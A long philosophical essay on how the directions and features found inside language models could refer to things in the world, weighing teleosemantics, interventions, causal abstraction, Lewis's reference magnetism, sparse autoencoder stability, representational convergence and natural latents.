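- The state carries information about some feature of the world through a causal chain, as smoke carries information about fire.
- Evolution or learning selected the state for carrying that information, so that tracking the feature is its function.

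The condition about selection allows for error. Detectors in a frog's visual system fire when a fly crosses its field of view, but they can also fire at a pellet. Frogs survived because their detectors tracked flies, so a detector that fires at a pellet has failed at its function. If the firing were about whatever caused it, it would be about pellets too, and the frog could never be wrong.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet the conditions in several ways. Developers often train models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favors the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If the raters reward true answers, this training can select states that track the facts. Predicting the next token can also favor such states, since knowing the facts helps to predict what people will write about them. The evidence for this includes Othello-GPT, a network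 in which researchers found representations of more than its training text. Learning within a single conversation might also give a state a temporary function while the parameters stay fixed.

If these conditions are right, they exclude many of the labels that a permutation allows. A direction that responds to texts about rabbits because people have seen rabbits and written about them has no such causal connection with the rabbits' proxies. The conditions also exclude a direction that separates texts well but has no effect on the output, because training can't have favored it for the information it carries.

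Cojocariu objects that the theory gained its credibility from the case of animals, whose states have functions like feeding and fleeing. Training selects a language model for the adequacy of its language, and in his view the model only inherits its link to the world from the human raters. He also concludes that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language.

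It isn't clear why a causal link that passes through a person shouldn't count. If a rater sees rain through the window and gives the answer "It is dry" a low score, the rain has affected the model's parameters through the rater. The frog's link to the fly also has intermediate steps, such as light and a retina. And if no linguistic test could detect grounding, a model's performance on such tests is no evidence that grounding is missing either. Cojocariu thinks it is missing because he holds the substantial view that grounding consists in an organism's felt encounters with the world.

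However, the raters' judgement affects what training selects for. Suppose that raters check 100 answers, half of them true, and approve 45 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones. A state that tracks truth agrees with their verdicts on 90 answers, while one that tracks what these raters find convincing could agree on all 100. If selection determines what a state is about, it therefore favors "convincing to the raters" over "true". The theory would then settle what the direction refers to, but not in the way the developers wanted. If a computer instead ran the model's programs and rewarded those that worked, the reward would not depend on raters' opinions.

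Selection also leaves part of the qua problem unsolved. Flies, frog food and small dark moving things occurred together in the ponds where frogs evolved, so a detector for any of the three would have fed the frogs equally well.

### Turning a knob

Correlations in data can leave open which variables produced them, but deliberately changing one thing, called an intervention, can often show which ones did. In the earlier example, a program draws a ball using two independent standard Gaussian numbers, z₁ for size and z₂ for brightness. The pictures alone could not rule out a rival description that rotates the two numbers by 45 degrees.

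Suppose that the decoder is linear and that somebody turns a knob on the program, which raises the variance of brightness from 1 to 4 and leaves size alone. We now have pictures from before and after. The rotated coordinates are (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Before the change, each had variance 1 and they were independent. After it, each has variance

(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5

and the covariance between them is

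(1 − 4)/2 = −1.5

Under the rotated description, one turn of the knob changed both variables and made them depend on each other. A learner who assumes that each intervention changes only one variable can reject this description and every other rotation except those by multiples of 90 degrees. With three variables, turning the knob would not rule out rotations that mix the other two, so the learner would need a second intervention, on one of them.

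As in Comon's theorem, the order and signs of the variables remain undetermined, and so does their scale if the learner can't assume that the original variances were 1. Theorems that use interventions typically leave the same properties undetermined.

The person who turned the knob can label the coordinate whose variance changed, because she knows what she did. But even she faces a version of the qua problem, because turning the knob on a real lamp changes the current and the temperature along with the light. She can separate these with further interventions, such as putting a filter in front of the lamp.

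### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers who study networks usually intervene on the activations rather than on the source of the data. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. If we copy this value in from a sentence whose giver was named first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". If the network does the same whenever researchers copy the corresponding part of its state, they take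 this as evidence that it implements the algorithm. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

To run the test, researchers must decide which part of the state corresponds to the variable. They choose an alignment map, a one-to-one function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, and copy some of these coordinates. If the map is linear, each coordinate measures the activations along a direction. However, the definition of causal abstraction, the match between algorithm and network, does not require a linear map.

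Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are with finite strings of text.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, some vector of activations would produce any given output.
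- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works as follows. No layer loses information, so the activations determine exactly which input the network received. The map can therefore put the value that the algorithm's variable has for that input into one new coordinate and keep the remaining information in the others. When a researcher copies that coordinate from another run, she creates a combination of coordinates that need never occur when the network runs normally. The map can be built to send this combination to any vector of activations, including one that produces the output the algorithm requires, so the network passes the test because the required outputs were built into the map.

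The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. In one experiment, small networks learned to report whether two pairs of vectors were alike, with the vectors equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, two of the three algorithms tested matched the network much less well in its third layer than in earlier layers, which might suggest that the variables are in the earlier layers. With flexible non-linear maps, both algorithms matched almost perfectly in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random parameters. The third algorithm stayed at about 50%, chance level, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that even their non-linear maps were too small to align it with the network.

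They then tested the sentences about givers on Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million, learned the task. But with non-linear maps the algorithm matched models of every size, and the match was 100% when their parameters were still random. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every step. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned, and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

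These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network with random parameters does not, so the skill must have come from the map. However, when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Testing maps on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a useful check, though a map that generalizes well could still have learned the task itself. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network on the task.

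Sutter and colleagues call the choice of maps a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, the test can't fail. Restricting the test to linear maps amounts to preferring simple ones, and that preference needs its own defense. The theorem about linear maps gives a partial defense for the last layer of next-token predictors, because a linear map is always enough to translate between two models with the same probabilities. But the theorem doesn't show that a network stores an algorithm's variables along directions.

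### Which side each constraint holds in place

Permuting the things that the texts are about would not change the result of any interchange test or steering experiment. These tests therefore constrain only the model side, and researchers get a name for the algorithm's variable, like "who gave the mango", from their own reading of the sentences. Causal histories, covariation and turns of a knob do connect a model with particular things, but they connect different parts of the model.

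| Constraint | What it connects | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from human usage | Things and the words in the output | A route from those words to a direction |
| Covariation and selection | Things and a direction | A choice among things that vary together |
| Changing the source of the data | A variable in the world and a coordinate | Somebody who knows what changed |
| Changing the activations | A direction and the output | A limit on the alignment map, and a link to the world |

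A researcher could combine several causal constraints to test the label "deception". She might ask volunteers to describe a film, tell a random half to lie about it, and check whether the reading along v is higher for the lies. She could then remove v from the model's activations and see whether the model still handles the lies differently from the truthful descriptions. The word "deception" would keep the reference it has in English.

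A lie can affect a language model only through text. If a liar and an honest person with a poor memory type the same words, the model computes the same vector for both. The reading along a direction labelled "lie" can therefore track lying only as far as the words reveal it, and "contains the signs of a lie" will fit the readings at least as well as "is a lie". A causal theorist can answer that the direction may still refer to lies, just as a frog's detector is about flies even though every fly reaches it as a pattern on the retina.

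For that answer to work here, training must have favored the direction because it tracked lies and not just signs of lying. This might have happened if the model was rewarded for identifying liars whom somebody had exposed by other means. Next-token prediction rewards only the right word, which sometimes depends on the lie itself, as when a character lies in the first chapter of a novel and the other characters find out in the tenth.

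## Naturalness and reference magnetism

Causal relations don't settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to their undetached parts, or to flies or to small dark moving things. In 1980 G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist, pointed out that realists could look for a constraint in the candidates themselves. On this proposal, only sets whose boundaries follow real similarities between things can be the extensions of predicates. Lewis took up the idea in 1983 and 1984 and made eligibility for reference a matter of degree. Philosophers now call the idea reference magnetism, because on this view natural properties attract words.

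### Truth against naturalness

Lewis held that the most natural properties are those that physicists aim to discover, such as mass, charge, and the colour and flavour of quarks. The shorter the chain of definitions connecting another property to these, the more natural it is. The chains that lead to cats and pencils are long, but those that lead to a random assortment of objects would be far longer. Lewis ranked the set of silver things above the set of metal things, green things below both, and grue things lower still. "Grue" is a word Nelson Goodman invented for anything that is green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis thought that even the set of grue things is more natural than most sets.

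This measure also answers one of Putnam's defenses of "cat*". Putnam argued that which predicate looks gerrymandered depends on which words a speaker learned first. Goodman's predicates have the same symmetry, since someone who learned "grue" and "bleen" first could define "green" by mentioning the date. Lewis's chains of definition all start from physics, so it doesn't matter which words a speaker learned first.

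The correct interpretation best balances making what speakers say true with assigning natural properties to their words. Suppose people sometimes mistake a hare for a rabbit at dusk and say "There's a rabbit".

| "Rabbit" is true of | How much of what people say is true | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | Nearly all | Moderate |
| Rabbits, and the hares that people mistook for them | Slightly more | Poor |
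| Everything that has mass | Very little | High |

"Rabbit" refers to rabbits because that interpretation does well on both truth and naturalness. The same reasoning explains why people had words for sticks and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks. Those properties are more natural, but interpreting people's words as referring to them would not have made sense of what they were saying. Lewis didn't specify exactly how to weigh truth against naturalness, and he expected some indeterminacy to remain as a result. He also allowed words to have unnatural referents when there is good reason. The English word "grue" refers to an unnatural property, and Lewis himself referred to an object made up of his coffee, the ink in a sentence, a sparrow and his left shoe.

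Reinterpreting a language through a proxy function preserves the truth value of every sentence, so only naturalness can favor one interpretation over the other, and even a small advantage is enough. If the function maps each cat to the cosmos minus that cat, defining the things "cat" is now true of requires defining cats and then adding a further step. If a permutation instead maps cats to cherries in no particular pattern, the definition would need a list of which cat goes with which cherry.

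### Rabbit parts and numbers

Lewis conceded in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits. Anyone who can define a rabbit can define an undetached part of one in a few more words. Definition length is too imprecise a measure for those few words to break the tie, as a defender might claim they do. If the best definition of a rabbit describes how its parts hang together, the parts may have to be defined first, which would give them the advantage. Naturalness is therefore much better at ruling out cherries than rabbit parts, and Lewis thought a sensible realist would not demand more. By the same standard, it could rule out most permuted labels for a direction and still leave open whether the direction stands for deceptive answers or for undetached parts of them.

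In *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007), Robert Williams argued that Lewis's solution has severe limitations. One difficulty comes from the theorem Quine used, which shows that a theory with finitely many axioms can be reinterpreted as true of nothing but numbers. Arithmetic can define the reinterpreted predicates. The length of these definitions depends on how complicated the theory is, whereas the length of a definition of "cat" in terms of quarks depends on how far biology is from physics. If arithmetic counts as basic vocabulary and biology is far enough from physics, numbers would be the more eligible referents, and they would make everything we say true.

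Nobody has written out either definition, so nobody knows which is longer. A defender of Lewis's constraint could add that no number has ever caused anyone to say "cat". Lewis would not have welcomed this, since he thought that causes matter only when speakers' descriptions mention them. Another reply stops using the length of definitions to measure naturalness. *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories* (Kawczyński, 2026) lists other marks of Lewis's natural properties, including that they ground genuine similarities and have causal powers. Being gold does better on both marks than being either gold or pyrite. But a measure of naturalness based on similarity and causal power would need its own way to compare cats with stars.

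Kawczyński mainly objects that nobody has defined naturalness well enough to apply it. He reports Michela Massimi's argument that scientists in different fields legitimately prefer different descriptions, as when thermodynamics and statistical mechanics each give an account of temperature. If naturalness varies with the field, it can't serve as the fixed starting point that Lewis's reply to Putnam requires.

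### Whose preference is it?

Naturalness might affect reference only because speakers care about it. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, distinguishes two versions of magnetism. On the strong version, naturalness helps to fix reference whatever speakers think. On the weak version, it matters because speakers' own theories mention it. If people take "gold" to name a fairly natural kind of stuff, the weak version is enough to explain why the word doesn't also cover fool's gold.

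Chalmers challenges the strong version of reference magnetism by asking whether naturalness can overrule the judgments speakers would make if they knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully. If it can, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, since a rectangle is simpler than the outline on the map, and nearly everybody would be badly wrong about Europe's borders. If it can't, it seems to affect reference through speakers' theories, as Lewis thought causes do. Chalmers finds it telling that naturalness matters a good deal for "mass", less for "weight" and hardly at all for "Canberra", which matches how strongly people are inclined to think of each as natural.

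The rectangle is less of a threat to Lewis than it looks, because it would make so many sentences about towns and borders false that any reasonable exchange rate between fit and naturalness would rule it out. But Lewis gave no exchange rate, so he cannot derive this result from his theory. He could say instead that naturalness only breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Chalmers agrees that something outside speakers' theories has to break the ties Newman described. But if naturalness always agrees with speakers' judgments, it would only need to fix the reference of the word "natural", and their theories could fix the rest. Chalmers considers this odd. He would look first to direct acquaintance with things and to the role of expressions in inference. He does give naturalness a small role when speakers are confused. Someone who answers "65 + 78" with 5 can still mean addition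 by "+", perhaps partly because addition is so natural.

The choice between the weak and strong versions matters more for a direction in a trained network than for English. The weak version needs somebody whose theory mentions naturalness. A researcher can stipulate that v stands for the most natural property that fits its readings, but she would again be describing how she uses a label. Only the strong version implies anything about what v would stand for if nobody had studied it.

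Lewis may not have held the strong version about words. In the 1984 paper he remarked that it would be better to start with people's beliefs and desires before turning to language, though he thought this would only move the problem, and that he was discussing words only to answer Putnam on Putnam's terms. The remark supports Wolfgang Schwarz's doubt that Lewis was a magnetist about words. If naturalness constrains what people believe and want, and words get their referents from the conventions of people who have those beliefs, then the constraint doesn't apply directly to a network. Somebody would first have to show that the network has beliefs or desires.

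### Toads and cardboard

Ruth Millikan's biosemantics replaces naturalness with the history of selection. On her theory, what a signal means depends on what earlier signals of its kind did for the systems that used them. Kawczyński prefers this theory to Lewis's because evolutionary biologists have said much more about selection than anybody has about naturalness.

His test case is a toad that hunts anything small and elongated that moves along its longest axis, even a strip of cardboard. As with the frog, selection seems to leave open whether the toad's detector is for food or for the moving shape. Kawczyński answers that the facts of evolution are determinate, whether or not biologists can find them out, and that small differences in fitness eventually settle such cases. This may be true of food and shape, which sometimes occur separately. But his reply doesn't answer Jerry Fodor's objection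 that selection cannot distinguish features that always occur together. Every animal with a heart has kidneys, so no difference in fitness could favor a detector for one over a detector for the other.

Naturalness would settle whether the toad's detector represents toad food or small long things moving lengthwise, though perhaps not in the way biologists would like. Small long things moving lengthwise can be defined in terms of geometry, whereas a definition of toad food needs a good deal of biology. By Lewis's measure, the detector would then represent the geometric property, and a toad that snaps at cardboard would not be making a mistake. Anyone who thinks the toad is mistaken has to prefer the less natural property because of the detector's history.

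### What sparsity prefers

Lewis ranked properties of things in the world. When researchers prefer simple directions, they rank vehicles, and a simple vehicle might stand for something very unnatural. Sparse autoencoders are a good place to compare the two preferences, because their training also strikes a balance. An autoencoder of this kind turns an activation vector h into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds h from the list. As Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe it, training minimizes

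‖h − ĥ‖² + α · penalty(z)

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector and the penalty grows with the number or size of the entries in use. The number α sets the exchange rate that Lewis left vague. Newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, and interpreters attach labels to these.

The sparsity penalty doesn't depend on what the entries stand for, so it can favor a gerrymandered property over a natural one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a latent for words that start with L that appears alongside a latent for the token "lion". Using both for "lion" would add a nonzero entry, which the penalty discourages, so the general latent may stay at zero there. Its activations would then fit "starts with L, except for 'lion'", a property more like "grue"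 than "green".

Comon's theorem assumes that the quantities that generated the data are independent. This is an assumption about the world and not only about the vehicles, but independence is not the same as naturalness. Lewis counted mass among the most natural properties, yet mass is not independent of volume, because larger things tend to be heavier, so a learner that accepts only independent coordinates could not return both.

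One way to test sparsity on its own terms is to check whether it selects the same vehicles when training is repeated. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting parameters. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, an algorithm paired each latent with a unique partner in the other autoencoder to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. It did this once by comparing the directions that read the activations and once by comparing the directions that rebuild them. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) Only 42% of the latents were shared. For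 autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents had convincing labels. The best description of one was "abbreviated country name" in citations of US Supreme Court cases. In a test of how well a description predicts which texts activate a latent, this description scored 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.10. Someone who had trained only the first autoencoder would have had a good label but no way to know that the latent would be missing from another run.

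Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoders' design. Older autoencoders with an explicit penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and larger autoencoders agreed less than smaller ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and used a more lenient test, which compared only the directions that rebuild the activations. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable latents had little effect on the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, and phrases 4.1% of the time for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones.

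Together, the unstable directions still filled much the same lower-dimensional part of the space in every run, as though each run had produced different axes for the same region. This is the same freedom as in the rotated ball pictures, in a part of the space where sparsity doesn't remove it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the training procedure, whose loss function has many local optima. A theorem that assumes the best possible solution may therefore be true even though the method in use doesn't find that solution.

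Stable latents are active more than twice as often as the others, which gives training more examples to learn them from. Their stability may therefore not show that they stand for more natural properties, even though phrases seem more like real units of language than substrings do. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite experiments in which automatic labelling gave plausible descriptions for autoencoders trained on transformers with random parameters. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that a latent stands for anything natural.

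Poldrack (2020) argues in *The physics of representation* for a connection between simple vehicles and the structure of the world. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, so there are far more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe, and no system could learn to recognize cats by trying them all. A network that succeeds after limited training must have built-in biases that suit the physical world, such as the bias of convolutional networks toward combining nearby pixels. If a restriction on a network improves its performance on new inputs, that is some evidence that the world has the structure the restriction favors.

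This seems right for restrictions that were in place while the network learned. It doesn't cover the sparsity of an autoencoder, which researchers impose after training and which contributed nothing to the network's success. It also yields only very general facts, such as that a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right, and those facts don't favor "cat" over "the front of a cat".

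### Models that come to agree

If networks with different designs and data ended up with the same representation, that might single out some vehicles without anyone having to choose a restriction. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models become more alike as they improve, even when one learns from images and another from text, because they all approach a representation that reflects the statistical structure of the world. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they measure this similarity by checking whether two models place the same items close together.

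Researchers disagree about how to read such measures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that the scores come out too high because representations with many dimensions look similar by chance, and because taking the best score over many pairs of layers raises them further. They corrected for both by comparing each score with the scores they got after scrambling which input went with which. After the correction, similarity in the whole arrangement of items largely stopped growing with model size. Agreement about which items are nearest neighbours still grew, and they named this weaker agreement after Aristotle.

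*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to a maximum over layers, so the question of whether models converge globally is still open.

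Some of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Training therefore made the models less alike. The measure is one of those that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

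Language models are more alike in their outputs than in their activations. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten models by measuring how far apart each model's next-token distributions were for many pairs of contexts. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for these distances and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. One would expect this difference, because an invertible linear map can change the distances between activations without changing the outputs.

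Picozzi also trained networks on artificial languages whose probabilities he had chosen. Changing the language changed the distances as he had designed, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. So the networks converged on the statistics of whatever language he gave them. Networks trained on a language with a common word for grue things and none for green ones would presumably have converged on grue.

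Models of real text agree for a similar reason. People write a great deal about weekends, mortgages and Democrats, so any good predictor of text needs to keep track of them, even though none of them is very natural in Lewis's sense. Agreement between an image model and a text model would be better evidence of structure in the world, because photographs don't depend on our vocabulary, although people still decide what to photograph.

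*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models. It raises the disjunction problem, the difficulty of explaining why a frog's detector is about flies and not flies-or-pellets. Two detectors that respond to both flies and pellets would agree perfectly. Similarity scores compare representational vehicles with each other, so permuting what the vehicles stand for would leave every score unchanged.

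### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from the world's side of the reference relation. In *Natural Latents*, they ask when two agents who make the same predictions must share a concept. They present this as a problem of indeterminacy and cite Quine, but the paper they cite is about theories that fit the same observations, which is a problem of underdetermination.

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and they assign the same probabilities to every combination of the two. Each also uses a latent variable, λ, to explain why X₁ and X₂ are related. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

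- Mediation: once we know λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so that P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to work out λ, so that λ = f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose a picture shows a bicycle whose frame is either red or blue, and let X₁ and X₂ be two small patches of the frame. Each patch shows the colour and may have a speck of dirt on it, independently of the other.

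| Candidate for λ | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour, and whether patch 1 has a speck | Yes | No, since patch 2 doesn't show the speck |
| A constant that carries no information | No, since the patches share a colour | Yes |

Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can always work out her latent from Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must contain all the information the patches share, including the colour. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so Alice must be able to work out her latent from either patch alone. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and the two differ at most by a renaming of their values, such as 0 and 1 for red and blue or the other way around.

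The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with the same coin. The two results nearly always agree, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result. But often no natural latent exists. If X₁ and X₂ are bits that agree 90% of the time, no informative quantity can be read with certainty from both. Using X₁ as the latent satisfies mediation, but X₂ leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁, out of a possible 1.

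Other conditions are hard to meet in practice. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and they have to assign exactly the same probabilities to them, which separately trained networks don't do. Bob's latent also has to account for everything the two observables have in common, and nobody has shown that a given direction in a network does that.

The natural latent condition constrains which properties a concept tracks, but not how a network encodes them. A network could encode a natural latent along a direction or tangled across a whole layer. The condition comes closer than sparsity to Lewis's naturalness, because a property that many separate things record is often fairly natural in his sense. Wentworth and Lorell's leading example is the temperature of a gas, which can be estimated from any sizable chunk of the gas. But the theorem would also cover properties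 that Lewis would not count as natural. If X₁ is a patch of the bicycle together with a chunk of gas, and X₂ is another patch together with another chunk, the natural latent combines the colour of the bicycle with the temperature of the gas. The reading of a scrambled thermometer that gave neighbouring temperatures unrelated numbers would also qualify, since scrambling only renames the temperatures.

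A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that can pass on only a limited amount of information to store natural latents. This is plausible, and if experiments confirmed it, a tight bottleneck in a network would be evidence about what its internal states track. They also point out that children learn a word from a handful of examples, so children must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear it. This is evidence that human learners rank possible referents, but shared biology could produce such a ranking whether or not it followed real similarities.

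The theorem also does not assign words to natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. An interpreter of a network likewise has to work out which words refer to which directions.

### Properties we have no words for

Magnetism allows a system to refer to natural properties that its interpreters have never noticed. By Lewis's ranking, quark flavour was a highly eligible referent long before anybody named it. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a program that looks for the reason why people in one community are dying younger. It searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and other sources, and finds a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unnamed disease, or it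 might cut across categories like "disease" and "violence" so thoroughly that people would not know what sort of thing to look for.

If the factor explains the deaths, Lewis could count it as more natural than many properties that English has words for. An interpreter who labels the corresponding direction with the closest English word would then choose the less natural property because it is the one she knows. Her label might fit most of the readings but still be wrong for the birds.

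She could instead coin a word, such as Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". If it means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", anybody can use it at once, but they learn no more from it than from a quotation in a language they can't read. If it takes over the system's own content, its users share the concept, but something has to give the word that content. People usually do this by deferring to experts whom they respect and believe know more than they do, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that either attitude is appropriate toward a program. Alternatively, a human label might capture part of what a direction stands for, as an English sentence can share part of its content with a painting it describes.

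Cappelen and Dever also doubt that the same facts have to fix reference for every kind of system. They say that names would not have referred by way of their histories if people had ignored those histories. They suggest, only as a possibility, that the meaning of GPT-3's sentences might depend on how the archive that supplied its training text collected pages. But they accept that not just any facts can fix content. The arrangement of quartz crystals in a pet rock, for example, gives us no reason to believe that the rock is saying it is snowing. A proposed account has to explain how the facts it cites could fix content that serves our purposes, such as explaining and assessing what a system does.

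Lewis placed his constraint in the referents so that it would hold whatever anybody decided or did. If Cappelen and Dever are right, whether it holds for English depends on facts about English speakers, and Chalmers's observations about "mass" and "Canberra" suggest the same. In that case, a researcher who wants to use naturalness to choose between the label "deception" and a gerrymandered rival has to argue separately that naturalness constrains what her network's directions stand for.

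## Structure inside a system and matches between systems

Lewis looked for a constraint on reference in the things referred to. Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright argued that the way speakers combine and process their words is enough to rule out schemes on which a word for rabbits refers to rabbit parts. Researchers can study the organization of a trained network directly. They can also compare two networks, sometimes closely enough to translate between them without any examples of matching items.

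### White rabbits and white legs

Quine thought that only words for identity, number and the like could show whether "gavagai" is true of rabbits or of their parts, and that a linguist could translate those words to suit either answer. Evans replied in 1975 that speakers show what a word is true of at an earlier stage, when they combine two simple words. Calvo Garzon's 1999 doctoral thesis, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, takes Quine's side and sets out the argument using Spanish words to represent the unknown language.

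People say "blanco gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit beside a sheet of white paper. Some overlap between white and rabbit isn't enough either. If several brown rabbits sat so that their white tails made one continuous patch, people would still dissent. They assent only when the white is spread in a certain way within the boundaries of one rabbit. Evans concluded that we have to take "gavagai" to be true of whole rabbits to explain when people assent to the compound.

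A follower of Quine could try to explain the same behaviour with undetached rabbit parts. "Blanco" then needs an extension that makes the compound fit that behaviour, and the obvious candidates fail.

| "Blanco" is true of | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| White things | A brown rabbit with a white leg has a white part, so people should assent |
| Parts of white rabbits | Nobody could call a sheet of paper "blanco" |
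| Parts of white things | The claw on the brown rabbit's white leg is part of a white thing, so people should assent |
| Parts of white rabbits when it occurs with "gavagai", and white things elsewhere | Nothing, but the word needs a special clause |

Calvo Garzon adapted the last row from a suggestion by Christopher Hookway. Evans also gave the example of a rabbit that is partly red and partly green. If "partly red" means "red" when applied to parts, and "partly green" means "green", then no part is both, since no part is red and green all over. Yet people would call the rabbit both partly red and partly green. Calvo Garzon avoids this problem by reading "partly red" as "part of a rabbit that has a red part", but this requires several more special clauses.

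### One state or two

Evans also had an answer to special clauses. In 1981 he proposed that a speaker understands a word by being in a single state, which explains how she responds to every sentence that contains it. A correct theory of her language should then have one axiom for each such state. He imagined a language whose ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One theory lists the truth conditions of all 100, and another has 21 axioms, one for each word and one for combining them. The two theories agree about every sentence, but suppose a speaker has a stroke and no longer understands "Fa". The theory with 21 axioms describes her better if she also loses the other eighteen sentences that contain "F" or "a", while the theory that lists all 100 describes her better if she loses only "Fa".

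By the same test, a speaker who follows Hookway's scheme should have one state for "blanco" when it occurs with "gavagai" and another when it occurs elsewhere. Neuroscientists cannot yet check this, but a researcher could run a similar check on a language model by removing a direction for "white" and seeing whether the model then mishandles both white rabbits and white paper.

The evidence about language models is mixed. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) reports Merullo and colleagues' finding that language models encode abstract relations by simple vector arithmetic, so the same step works for many different words. But the sparse autoencoder feature for words starting with L stays at zero for "lion" because another feature covers it, so describing the feature requires an exception much like Hookway's. That exception may come from the autoencoder's penalty rather than the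 language model, so whether Evans's assumption holds is still an open empirical question.

However, even a clear result in Evans's favor would not affect Quine's general argument. A proxy function reinterprets every word in the same way, so the new theory has one axiom for each axiom of the ordinary theory, and every derivation goes through in the same steps. The rabbit with the white leg is not a counterexample, because it isn't white, so its proxy isn't the proxy of a white thing. Evans's test compares the structure of a theory with the structure of a speaker, so it can't distinguish two theories with the same structure.

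### Simpler theories and simpler concepts

In 1997 Wright objected to Hookway's scheme on the grounds of simplicity alone. In physics, the simpler of two theories may be false, because the world may be complicated. But Quine denied that there are any facts beyond the evidence that a translation could get wrong. Wright argued that a follower of Quine therefore can't say that the simpler scheme might be false. He concluded that the best theory by ordinary standards should count as the true one.

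Calvo Garzon rejects this argument, but he also offers a deviant scheme, the "99%-urp" scheme, that is meant to be as simple as the ordinary one. "Urp" is short for "undetached rabbit part". A brown rabbit with one white leg has no white part that makes up 99 percent of it, while a red and green rabbit does have parts of that size that are partly red and partly green. So "blanco" can keep its ordinary extension without a special clause. Counting still takes some adjustment, since each rabbit has many overlapping parts of that size.

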